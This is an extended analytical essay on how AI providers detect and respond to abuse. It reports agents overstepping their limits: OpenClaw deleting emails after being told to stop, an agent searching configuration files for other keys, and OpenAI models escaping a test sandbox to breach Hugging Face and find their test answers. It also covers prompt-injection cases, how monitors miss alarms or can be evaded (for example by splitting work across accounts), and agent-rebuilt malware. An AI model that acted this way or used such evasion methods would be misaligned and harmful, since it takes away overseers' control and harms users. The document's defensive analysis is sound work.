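Attackers change their methods when a defence starts to hurt them, so a monitor's test results start going out of date once a provider switches it on. Stein and colleagues describe an "adversarial cycle" with four phases. In the attack phase, the defenders haven't noticed the attack. In the detect phase, they know about it but are still preparing a response, for example by training a classifier. The defence phase begins when the response works and lasts until the attacker notices. In the mutate phase, the attacker looks for a way round the response, and the cycle starts again when they find one.

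The attacker controls the first two phases and the defender controls the last two. Defenders therefore try to detect and respond to attacks sooner, and to make their responses harder to notice and evade. An attack ends when it is no longer worthwhile for the attacker.

### A rough answer today or a better one tomorrow

In one phishing attack on Facebook, the attackers at first used a few hijacked accounts to send links to a fake login page. Everyone who fell for it gave them another account to send from, and within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour, responded immediately and then improved the response to return accounts to their owners. The number of messages fell as the attackers ran out of accounts.

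When an attack grows this fast, waiting for a better classifier can do more harm than using a poor one. Stein and colleagues argue that a false-positive rate of 2 per cent today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than 1 per cent tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. The rough classifier makes about 20 mistakes and the better one about 1,000. To respond faster, Facebook's engineers also built a small programming language that let them add new features to a classifier while the system was running. Previously, adding a feature meant writing code, reviewing it and installing it on thousands of machines.

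Deploying a rough rule quickly is worthwhile only if its false positives grow with the size of the attack. A monitor that reads all traffic can wrongly flag any user, however small the attack is. At a provider with 10 million sessions a day, a 2 per cent false-positive rate would flag about 200,000 harmless sessions on the first day, and waiting for a classifier with a 1 per cent rate would halve that number. A provider that needs to respond quickly should therefore apply a rough rule only to traffic that resembles the attack. If 1,000 harmless sessions resemble it, the rule would wrongly flag about 20 of them.

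Some responses take weeks. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes an attack on a passenger service's promotional offers that peaked between October and mid-November. Staff reduced it in late November by pausing some of the offers, but the new detection system didn't go live until 19 December. The attack never returned to its peak, though other new rules were running too, so this can't be attributed to the system alone. Pausing an offer also affects honest customers, but it works the same day. An AI provider could similarly withhold one capability from new accounts while its investigators work.

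### Hiding and delaying the response

Facebook hid some of its responses to make the defence phase longer. A suspected phisher could still see the messages they had sent, but the intended victims couldn't. Facebook also tried to mislead attackers who used "attack canaries", which are test messages sent to find out whether an attack is getting through.

Koskinas explains in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* why the games company Riot delays some of its responses to cheating in Valorant, a shooting game. If Riot blocked a cheat immediately, the cheat's developer could quickly try new versions until one worked. A delay makes each attempt take longer. Riot bans some cheaters in a monthly wave, and Blizzard periodically bans tens of thousands of Overwatch players at once when it has new ways to detect cheats. These practices show that experienced defenders believe in batching bans,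 but neither company compares its waves with immediate bans, so we can't tell from them whether batching works.

In 2017, Instagram tested delayed enforcement against services that people paid to get them more followers. The services logged in to their customers' accounts and followed strangers, hoping that some would follow back. For six weeks, Instagram immediately blocked follows above a daily limit for a tenth of accounts. For another tenth, it let the extra follows through and removed them a day later. The services reacted to the blocks at once, reducing their activity to just below the limit and then repeatedly testing whether they could exceed it. They didn't react to the delayed removals, even when Instagram extended them to 90 per cent of accounts for a week.

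Instagram removed the same excess follows whether it blocked them or deleted them a day later, but only blocking showed the services where the limit was. Over the following months, the services moved the blocked activity to other networks that the countermeasure didn't cover. One later moved its follows back to a network where Instagram was still deleting them after a day. Blocking had some success too, since another service couldn't find a lasting way around it and eventually listed everything it sold as out of stock.

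Delay did little harm to Instagram because it could undo a follow. If Anthropic had waited two weeks to ban Alibaba's accounts while they were running at their peak rate, it would have given away about 40 million more answers, which it couldn't take back. Banning in batches makes more sense for accounts that a reseller has opened but hasn't used yet. The provider could watch them, find others like them and close them all together.

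Riot also saw cheating rise when it couldn't release new detections during its holiday break. The share of ranked games with a cheater briefly reached 10 per cent in Brazil. After updates resumed, the worldwide share fell below 1 per cent. Players' extra free time over the holidays may explain part of the rise, but its timing closely matched the break in updates.

Fast bans have a side effect that Koskinas calls "ragehacking". The median cheater in 2024 completed only six games before being banned, and some cheaters responded by cheating as blatantly as they could while their accounts lasted. A thief who expects a stolen API key to last an hour has the same reason to hurry. Limits on how quickly an account's usage can grow, like Anthropic's, are therefore useful alongside fast bans.

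To make the mutate phase longer, defenders can use signals that are hard to change, as Facebook did, or remove the feature that attackers are manipulating. According to Anthropic, distillers often edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so starting with Fable 5.1 the company stopped new API accounts from making such edits. But attackers may find it easier to switch to another model. Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model, because its employees thought those had weaker safeguards.

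### Twelve thousand test requests

One of the AI developers that Anthropic accuses of illicit distillation sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for getting it to reveal its reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the developer then used them in a larger campaign.

A spammer sends test messages for the same purpose, but typically to find out whether one message gets through. The developer's search was broader because it looked for any technique that would. Even if the safeguards had stopped 99.9 per cent of the techniques, about 12 would have worked, and one may be enough. The search was also small compared with the traffic of a large campaign. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent 12,000 requests about every six minutes.

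An AI provider has a harder time misleading such a test than Facebook does. A phisher needs access to someone else's inbox to find out whether a message arrived, but the developer could read Claude's answers directly. However, the provider has the answers too. If it can link thousands of requests that have the same aim but different wording, they stand out, and it can use the ones that worked to learn what to fix before the larger campaign begins. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the experiment in time to do this.

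### GTG-20006: malware that agents rebuild

In September 2026, Anthropic described an espionage group, GTG-20006, that it links to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, armed forces and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware. When one had, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use in attacks. People intervened mostly to refine the agents' instructions. Some of the malware also blocked security updates on a victim's computer, which kept new detections from reaching it.

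The group had automated the two steps that defenders try to slow down, noticing a defence and getting round it. New detections used to slow attackers down, but Anthropic concludes that with AI, capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can produce them.

The case doesn't establish anything beyond the theory. Anthropic gives no figures for how many detections the agents defeated, how long a rebuild took or what it cost, and doesn't compare the agents' speed with the security companies' response times. Automatic mutation is also older than language models. Zeltser's *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* gives the example of polymorphic malware, which changes its own form to avoid recognition. Agents can probably make deeper changes. OpenAI saw a smaller benefit among people who used its models for phishing emails and scripts.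 They could adjust more quickly when something failed, but OpenAI found no evidence that they gained abilities beyond well-known public techniques.

Anthropic's claim is about "static detections", which recognise known features of malware. An attacker can often install a security product and test malware against it in private. An AI provider's monitor can't be tested privately, because every test is a request that the provider may record. GTG-20006 used Claude to rebuild its malware, which gave Anthropic a record of the method. A group that ran a downloadable model on its own computers would leave no such record.

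Behaviour may also be harder to disguise than a file. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of adaptive malware, analyses a detector that counts unusual actions and raises an alarm when there are too many to be chance. Let q be the share of normal actions that look unusual, and d the amount by which the attacker's share is higher. The number of actions the detector needs to see is about

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × q(1 − q) / d²

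where z₁ rises as the defender demands fewer false alarms and z₂ rises as the defender demands higher recall. In the study's example, N is about 240.

Speed doesn't appear in the formula. An attacker who works at half speed takes twice as long to reach 240 actions, but also twice as long to finish the job. To escape, the attacker can finish in fewer actions or make them look more normal, since halving d raises N fourfold, to 960. Splitting the work between accounts that the provider can't link also helps, because the count starts again in each account.

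### Telling customers why

mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, objects that the limits Anthropic at first hid on some AI development work were as invisible to customers hit by mistake as to attackers. The company had disclosed that the limits existed, but Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure was in a 319-page safety document.

Hiding a countermeasure is particularly harmful on an AI service because the customer receives the answer directly. The provider can hide a countermeasure only by delaying it or by changing the answer. Anthropic can, for example, add instructions to Claude's system prompt when a classifier flags a user as possibly producing spam or malware. If the classifier is wrong, a programmer may build on a poor answer, whereas after a refusal they would have known to look for help elsewhere.

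OpenAI has moved towards telling users when security checks affect them. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a forum discussion, quotes OpenAI's plan to notify people when these checks switch them to another coding model. OpenAI's later guidance describes temporary extra checks on accounts with potentially risky activity. Users can choose a faster, weaker model that skips the checks, but OpenAI says its coding agent won't use this option to switch models without telling the user.

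A provider can tell customers when it has acted without revealing how it detected the activity. For example, it could say that it stopped a request over cybersecurity concerns and explain how to appeal, but keep its detection signals and thresholds secret. An attacker would learn little more from this than from the refusal itself.

Some honest customers need to know more than the category. A penetration tester who is told the category can apply for approved access, but a company that the provider has wrongly linked to a reseller needs to know which link to dispute. A reviewer could reasonably explain more to an established business than to the holder of a day-old account, although thieves who controlled the business's account would get the explanation too.

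### Automating the investigation

Defenders can use agents to shorten the detect phase. Shen and colleagues report that Notion's agents search logs and combine evidence in a few minutes, which used to take a person an hour. In the design they recommend, the agent that investigates cannot punish anyone, but it can draft new detection rules for the team to test before use. A separate agent may take one narrow type of action when it is highly confident, and the team checks samples of its decisions. Shen and colleagues give no error rates, so it is unclear whether the faster investigations are accurate.

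*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 security alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to an attack. The agents could search the network's records before closing an alert or passing it to a person. Five common designs wrongly closed at least 40 per cent of the attack alerts. These agents often treated a search that found nothing as proof that the alert was harmless. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 mistakes this way but introduced 79 new ones.

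The researchers then divided the work between several agents. One plans the investigation and commits to a decision, another runs the searches, and a third challenges the decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A fourth judges the case, requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for passing it to a person, and can order another round of searches. This design missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and passed 18.4 per cent of all alerts to people, which implies about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts.

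If those error rates held for the provider in the earlier base-rate example, people would have to check about 200 of its 10,090 daily alerts, and those would include 87 of the 90 real cases. But the test was unusually easy in one respect, because two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A rule that flagged only those two types would have missed fewer attacks than the agents did, with no false alarms. The agents didn't have this information, so the comparison between designs is still useful, but the 3.1 per cent miss rate is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

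*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks in a simulation of a large technology company. A language model that could close alerts removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it saw, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. It removed more attacks when attackers wrote innocent explanations into the records it read. Further training by trial and error made a small model worse at recognising new types of attack, so continual retraining doesn't necessarily help a defence adapt.

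The model did better when fixed rules limited its authority. The most suspicious alerts went straight to people, and the model could close others only when it was at least 90 per cent confident. In three simulated environments, the whole system found 61 per cent of attacks with about six false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement. In three new environments, the system found 57 per cent and the model dismissed four. But the system found only 17 per cent of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. An attacker who invents something new would therefore often raise no alert for a language model to judge.

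Software can also learn which response to use. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that does this for social networks, including Instagram. One response was a warning that users had to acknowledge before continuing. Some operators of data-scraping programs learned to get past it almost immediately. A weighted count of scraping requests still fell by 24 per cent in about a month, although this before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

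### When an intrusion takes three hours

Several of the intrusions that Anthropic reported in 2026 took two to three hours, so detection in the eighth hour, as at Facebook, would have come too late. Suppose an agent makes a request every eight seconds for three hours, for a total of 1,350 requests. If a monitor raises an alarm after 240 requests, as in the *Whetstones* example, the alarm comes after 32 minutes. The table shows how much of the intrusion the attacker completes before different responses take effect.

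| Response after the alarm | Requests completed | Share of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | 240 | 18% |
| Five-minute investigation by an agent | About 280 | 21% |
| One-hour investigation by a person | 690 | 51% |
| Investigation the next morning | 1,350 | 100% |

The time people take to respond matters more as attackers speed up. If ten agents shared the work, the alarm would come after about three minutes and the intrusion would be over after 18 minutes, but a person would need an hour to investigate.

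The first response to a suspected intrusion therefore has to be automatic and mild enough to use on uncertain evidence. The provider could pause the session or hold back the next command. An agent could then collect the evidence in a few minutes, and a person could decide later whether to close the account. The pause would warn the attacker, which is a good reason to hide or delay a response to spam, but waiting during an intrusion would give the attacker more time to harm the victim.

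## Harmful actions the account holder did not intend

An automatic pause suits almost any suspected attack, whoever is behind it. What happens to the account afterwards should depend on whether its owner intended the harm, and agents sometimes cause harm that their owners did not expect.

Banning an account cuts off an abuser's access and makes it harder for them to return, but this does little good when the account holder is innocent. Suppose a company's agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and starts sending customer records to a stranger. Blocking the transfer protects the records just as well as closing the account, and it lets the company keep using the model for everything else. A ban also doesn't affect the page's author, who needs no account, and the page stays online for other agents to read. If the company moves to another provider and gives its new agent the same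 job, that agent may follow the same instruction.

Stein and colleagues describe how Facebook handled similar cases. It returned compromised accounts to their owners, and it mostly educated "creepers", real users who bothered other people, instead of deleting their accounts. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is much like a compromised account, except that the attacker never logs in, so there is no intruder to lock out and no stolen credential, such as an API key, to cancel.

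An agent that oversteps its task is more like a creeper. The provider can teach the owner to give clearer instructions or fewer permissions. It can also retrain the model, whereas Facebook couldn't retrain its users. For a team of agents that together neglect a risk, the nearest match on a social network is probably a chain letter, though not a close one, because each person who forwards it contributes very little to the harm.

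### Instructions from an outsider

Prompt injection works because a model reads its owner's request and the contents of a web page or email as parts of one text, and can mistake one for the other. Srikumar and Nguyen give two examples. An instruction hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's browsing agent, Comet, to the user's banking site to extract login details. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker email the assistant an instruction to send out the user's sensitive files, and the user didn't have to click on anything.

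The provider's records often show where a harmful instruction came from. In deliberate misuse, it is usually in the user's messages, while a planted instruction is in the result of a tool call, such as the text of a page the agent opened. Facebook seldom had such direct evidence that an account's owner was innocent. This evidence isn't proof, though, since a criminal could publish a page of instructions and send their own agent to read it.

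The provider doesn't have to know why an agent tried something dangerous before it acts. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do so. The agent may be overeager, it may misunderstand how much an action will affect, a planted instruction may have hijacked it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, which the company said it had not seen in practice. The defence in all four cases is to block the action, and the cause matters only for what the provider does next.

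### Agents that overstep

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) retells the case of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

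Anthropic's internal log has less dramatic examples. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent failed to log in and, instead of asking for permission, began searching configuration files for other keys that might work. That search would look like theft to a monitor trained on intrusions, although the agent was only trying to finish its task.

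*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases. In one, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts the user's confidential code there under the user's name. Four models ran every task in three harnesses, at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, and the rate was almost the same at both levels of effort.

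The rate for everyday work may well be lower, because the researchers started from known failures and deliberately left the forbidden action possible. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. Across 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressure from the task, and in 17.6 per cent of runs with a planted instruction. A provider that guards only against planted instructions would therefore miss much of the problem.

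More than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm to anyone's safety or privacy. A monitor that looks for harm would miss these cases. A provider has little reason to intervene in them, but the owner would probably still want to know about them.

### When does a session become harmful?

A monitor can stop an action only if it raises the alarm before the action happens. Most tests of monitors check only whether they can identify a harmful conversation, so a monitor gets full marks even if it notices a theft after the data has gone. Pramod and colleagues also ask when the conversation becomes harmful. They define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when it carries out the overall goal. An alarm is on time if it comes within this window.

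Their worked example shows deliberate misuse. A user splits the theft of an invented company's data into small requests and mixes in unrelated harmless ones. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

| Message | What the agent does | A first alarm here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email to trick staff into revealing their passwords | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | On time (the window opens) |
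| 41–44 | Collects passwords from the replies | On time |
| 51 | Logs in as an employee | On time |
| 67 | Announces that it will send financial data to the attacker | On time |
| 68 | Makes the tool call that sends it | On time (the window closes) |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Too late |

Drafting the email doesn't start the detection window, because an unsent draft harms nobody. The window ends so late that a monitor gets full credit for first reacting at message 67, when the agent has already stolen several passwords and used one.

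This window is 44 messages long, but the median is 10 for split tasks and 2 for injections. An agent that obeys a planted instruction typically says what it is about to do and then does it. A monitor that checks sessions every few minutes would nearly always be too late, so the check has to come between the agent's decision and the tool call.

### Judging the action instead of the words

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. They include 1,165 multi-step tasks, half of them harmful, and 582 harder versions of the harmful ones with harmless requests mixed in. In another 1,644, the agent refuses partway through. The remaining 2,828 contain injections and begin with recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public test in which the planted message claims to come from the user. In a third of these, the agent ignores the message and finishes its real task, and Pramod and colleagues count those as harmless.

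They tested 17 monitor configurations, which differed mainly in how much of the transcript they read and in whether they judged its content or the agent's latest action. The table shows four of them, all run on Gemma 4, a small model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The other columns show results when the monitor could flag at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts.

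| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: caught | Split tasks: caught on time | Injections: AUC | Injections: caught on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one message, judges the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Reads everything, judges the content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | Couldn't meet the limit |
| Reads everything, judges the action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| One step picks out quotations, another scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

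The monitor that judges content does no better than chance on injections because the malicious text is in every transcript, including those where the agent ignored it. Even at its least sensitive setting, it flagged 63 per cent of the harmless transcripts. Such an alarm could warn an owner that a page is dangerous, but it can't show whether the agent needs to be stopped. Asking the same model to judge the agent's action solved the problem, with almost no loss of performance on split tasks.

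All the monitors were poor at locating the start of harm in split tasks. The best monitor caught 93 per cent of these tasks but only half on time, and nearly all the mistimed alarms were early. An early alarm still prevents the harm, but it gives a reviewer little evidence, since the agent may have only searched the web and written a draft. The timing results also slightly overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same data they tested it on. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the share of split tasks caught on time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

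Most of the monitors that judge actions also flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the transcripts in which the agent refused to take the first harmful action. A provider that relied on these monitors would often interrupt an agent that had just behaved well.

One Gemma model wrote all the new agent messages and made up the results of their tool calls, so no tool ran. Real systems return longer and messier results. Models also picked the message where each harm window in the split tasks opens. When a model from another company repeated this on 40 transcripts, it picked the same message in only 27, so some of the poor timing may reflect differing judgements about where harm begins. The 10 per cent limit is far too loose for live use, because it would allow a million false alarms a day at the illustrative provider, which has 10 million daily sessions.

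### Action checks in coding agents

Companies already use such checks in coding agents, with far fewer false alarms. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. Anthropic gives this classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions planted in those results never reach it. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

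Another program scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning and lets the agent continue.

In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts against each of several agents. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 19 per cent succeeded without checks and 5.8 per cent succeeded with Codex's own action reviewer on. Even without auto mode, about 0.1 per cent succeeded against the Claude models, so nearly all of their resistance came from the models themselves rather than auto mode's classifier. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, which could change the comparison.

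Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each action could do and how clearly the user had asked for it. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where users approved each action and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. Still, the figures don't support the idea that asking the owner to approve every action is the safe option.

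Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. The agent normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with no internet access. When it wants to do something outside, a second agent decides whether to allow it. Out of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample of the company's own use,

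- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review
- the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7
- after 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

Without the reviewer, the users would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. In tests on invented cases, the reviewer refused 90 per cent of overeager actions and 99 per cent of the main kinds of injection. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the seven real refusals were justified. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it doesn't review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

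A check on actions can also miss commands that do more than they seem to. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed, each exactly what the user had requested. A deployment tool also overwrote the project's source code, and a database command also deleted three tables. The paper proposes giving the reviewer a short report of a command's effects, which in the second case showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. With these reports, the reviewer blocked both commands and gave reasons that led the agent to a safe way of doing each job. The median approval took 3.2 seconds with the report, about the same as without it.

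### Teams in which nobody checks

These checks help little when the harm comes from something no agent did. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

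A single agent did the whole job, while in the teams a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A provider therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model behaves alone or how the same team did on another task.

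The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave problems to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer failures. When they noticed one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across all five models, the single agent's programs detected 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team's. When the researchers controlled for whether an agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

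This evidence is good but not conclusive. The model that checked the transcripts for these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgement, although it had to quote evidence for everything it marked. All the models were Anthropic's, and in the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of them.

The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points, and the written requirements alone added 15. Letting the agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help.

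Each agent in the ordinary team did roughly what it was told, so a monitor that judged one action at a time would probably have found nothing to block. The best place to look is the manager's session, which contains all the instructions it sent out. Pramod and colleagues make the same point about harmful tasks split between agents. Claude Code's auto mode already checks the instructions when one agent hands work to another, because the second agent would otherwise assume they reflect what the user wants, and it checks again when the results come back. Neither check is designed to notice a missing test. To catch one, the software that runs the team could refuse to finish until some agent had tested the whole program, or tell the owner that none had.

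### Telling the owner

Owners need to be told about the problem because they often can't see it themselves. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts, found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect, and then questioned 73 experienced users. These users thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure found it easier to spot than people who had only imagined it. This suggests that a clear explanation after one incident could help an owner catch the next, much as education helped Facebook's creepers.

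But owners stop reading permission requests if the agent makes too many. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of these requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything. Yet users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. People evidently pay attention when questions are rare and they can understand what depends on their answer.

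Ideally, an agent would know when to ask the user before acting. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest, though this may be because more careful agents are both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. *DelegationBench* (2026) suggests that models are unreliable judges of when to ask. For example, moving a generated file to the bin is a reasonable way to clean up a folder, but an agent should ask before deleting it permanently. A simple keyword rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models tested did. Presenting the same decision in another equivalent way changed how often a model went ahead by up to 52.5 percentage points. A separate check that stops the action and then involves the owner is therefore safer than relying on the agent to ask.

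The owner should also be able to contest a block. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a Codex user can pick a refused action from a list and approve one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse if company policy doesn't allow user overrides. This handles a false alarm in seconds, without an appeal or a suspended account. If the same agent keeps getting blocked and its owner ignores the notices, the provider can withdraw only the capability involved, which is much milder than a ban.

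The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer's agent had been using Alibaba Cloud's official tool for about an hour when its requests began to fail. Some of the error messages contained instructions for the agent to provide the developer's login name and email address, the location of his code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said that frequent calls by an agent had triggered a defence against automated abuse. The developer found that a single request could produce the same response if it carried the official tool's identifying text. He supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

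The company had in effect used prompt injection on its own customer. An agent trained to resist planted instructions would have ignored the request, and a determined abuser could have filtered it out, so the method would have worked best on the poorly protected agents of honest customers. Alibaba Cloud has promised to stop sending such prompts and to use countermeasures only with conclusive evidence of malicious use. It could have returned an ordinary error message about blocking unusually frequent calls and asked the developer, rather than his agent, for an explanation.

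## Victim reports, stored records and sharing between companies

A customer whose agent misbehaves can complain to the provider. But when a customer uses an agent to rob or deceive someone else, the victim usually has no account with the provider and may not know that an AI model was involved. Social networks can get reports from victims more easily, because the people who receive spam are also their users.

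### Labels from the people who receive the spam

Stein and colleagues name two advantages that Facebook had over its attackers: knowledge of what is normal across the whole site, and feedback from users. Users gave feedback deliberately when they marked a message as spam or reported an account, and unintentionally when they deleted a post or turned down a friend request. Engineers call such a judgement of a single case a label, and they need labels to train classifiers and measure how often the classifiers are wrong. Facebook's users supplied these labels for free, often while an attack was still going on.

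A platform has to weigh these reports by who sends them. A careful user might mark 60 per cent of the spam they receive and 2 per cent of their ordinary messages, so a report from them is 30 times as likely for spam as for an ordinary message. A careless user might mark 60 per cent of the spam and 30 per cent of everything else, so their report is only twice as likely for spam. If 1 message in 1,000 is spam, two independent reports raise the probability that a message is spam to about 47 per cent if they come from careful users, but only to 0.4 per cent if they come from careless ones.

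Attackers can exploit this system by sending reports that aren't independent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose documents covered an attempt to silence a man on X. The documents say operators posted abuse under his tweets until he argued back, then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the reports, but X had restricted the man's account by late November 2025. Facebook limited how many reports one person could make, which helps less against a thousand fake users than against a single malicious one.

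### Victims outside the service

AI providers also collect feedback, but it comes from their customers. These reports work fairly well for detecting agent misbehaviour and stolen keys, because someone whose agent has deleted their email, or whose stolen key has run up a $25,000 bill, has good reason to contact the provider. But criminals who get the malware they asked for have no reason to report it.

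OpenAI investigated one scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. Social media ads led the men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them on to Telegram. There, staff pressed them for larger and larger payments, using ChatGPT to write and translate the messages. A victim might have reported the ad or the Telegram account, but was unlikely to think of contacting OpenAI. In a second scam, fake law firms offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. The FBI and at least one of the real law firms that the scammers impersonated published warnings, but OpenAI had to find this outside evidence itself.

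Even companies with good records can struggle to identify the model behind an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent. But according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company couldn't tell which model powered the agent or whether a provider had hosted it.

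Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. During an internal evaluation, they had escaped from a sealed test environment and searched for the answers to their test. The two companies described the break-in differently, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face said the agent had first got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events but still needed OpenAI to identify the models. No customer intended this attack, but identifying the models would have been just as difficult if one had.

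### Finding cases without the victim

Providers can get tips from other companies. OpenAI began one investigation after a lead from Meta, which banned a set of Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. A user, probably in Russia, had used ChatGPT to write posts for the pages and sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions in Russian. Meta could see the pages and who ran them, while OpenAI could see the user ordering and editing the articles.

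Investigators can also search the open web for text their own model wrote. In an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, a user generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57 to over 150,000, a measure of reach that OpenAI couldn't have got from its own records. Such searches have to allow for small edits. In another operation, the published version of an article matched ChatGPT's almost word for word, but somebody had removed the dashes.

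Sometimes offenders document the harm themselves. The Cambodian scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim and how much the scammers hoped to extract in the final payment. OpenAI estimated from these inputs that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it couldn't verify the figures, and staff may exaggerate in reports to a boss.

A provider could learn about resellers with test accounts. It would buy access like any other customer, send requests that contain an unusual phrase, and look for the phrase in its own traffic. Each account where the phrase turns up is one that the reseller uses. If the reseller picks one of n accounts at random for each request, k marked requests expose, on average,

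n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^k)

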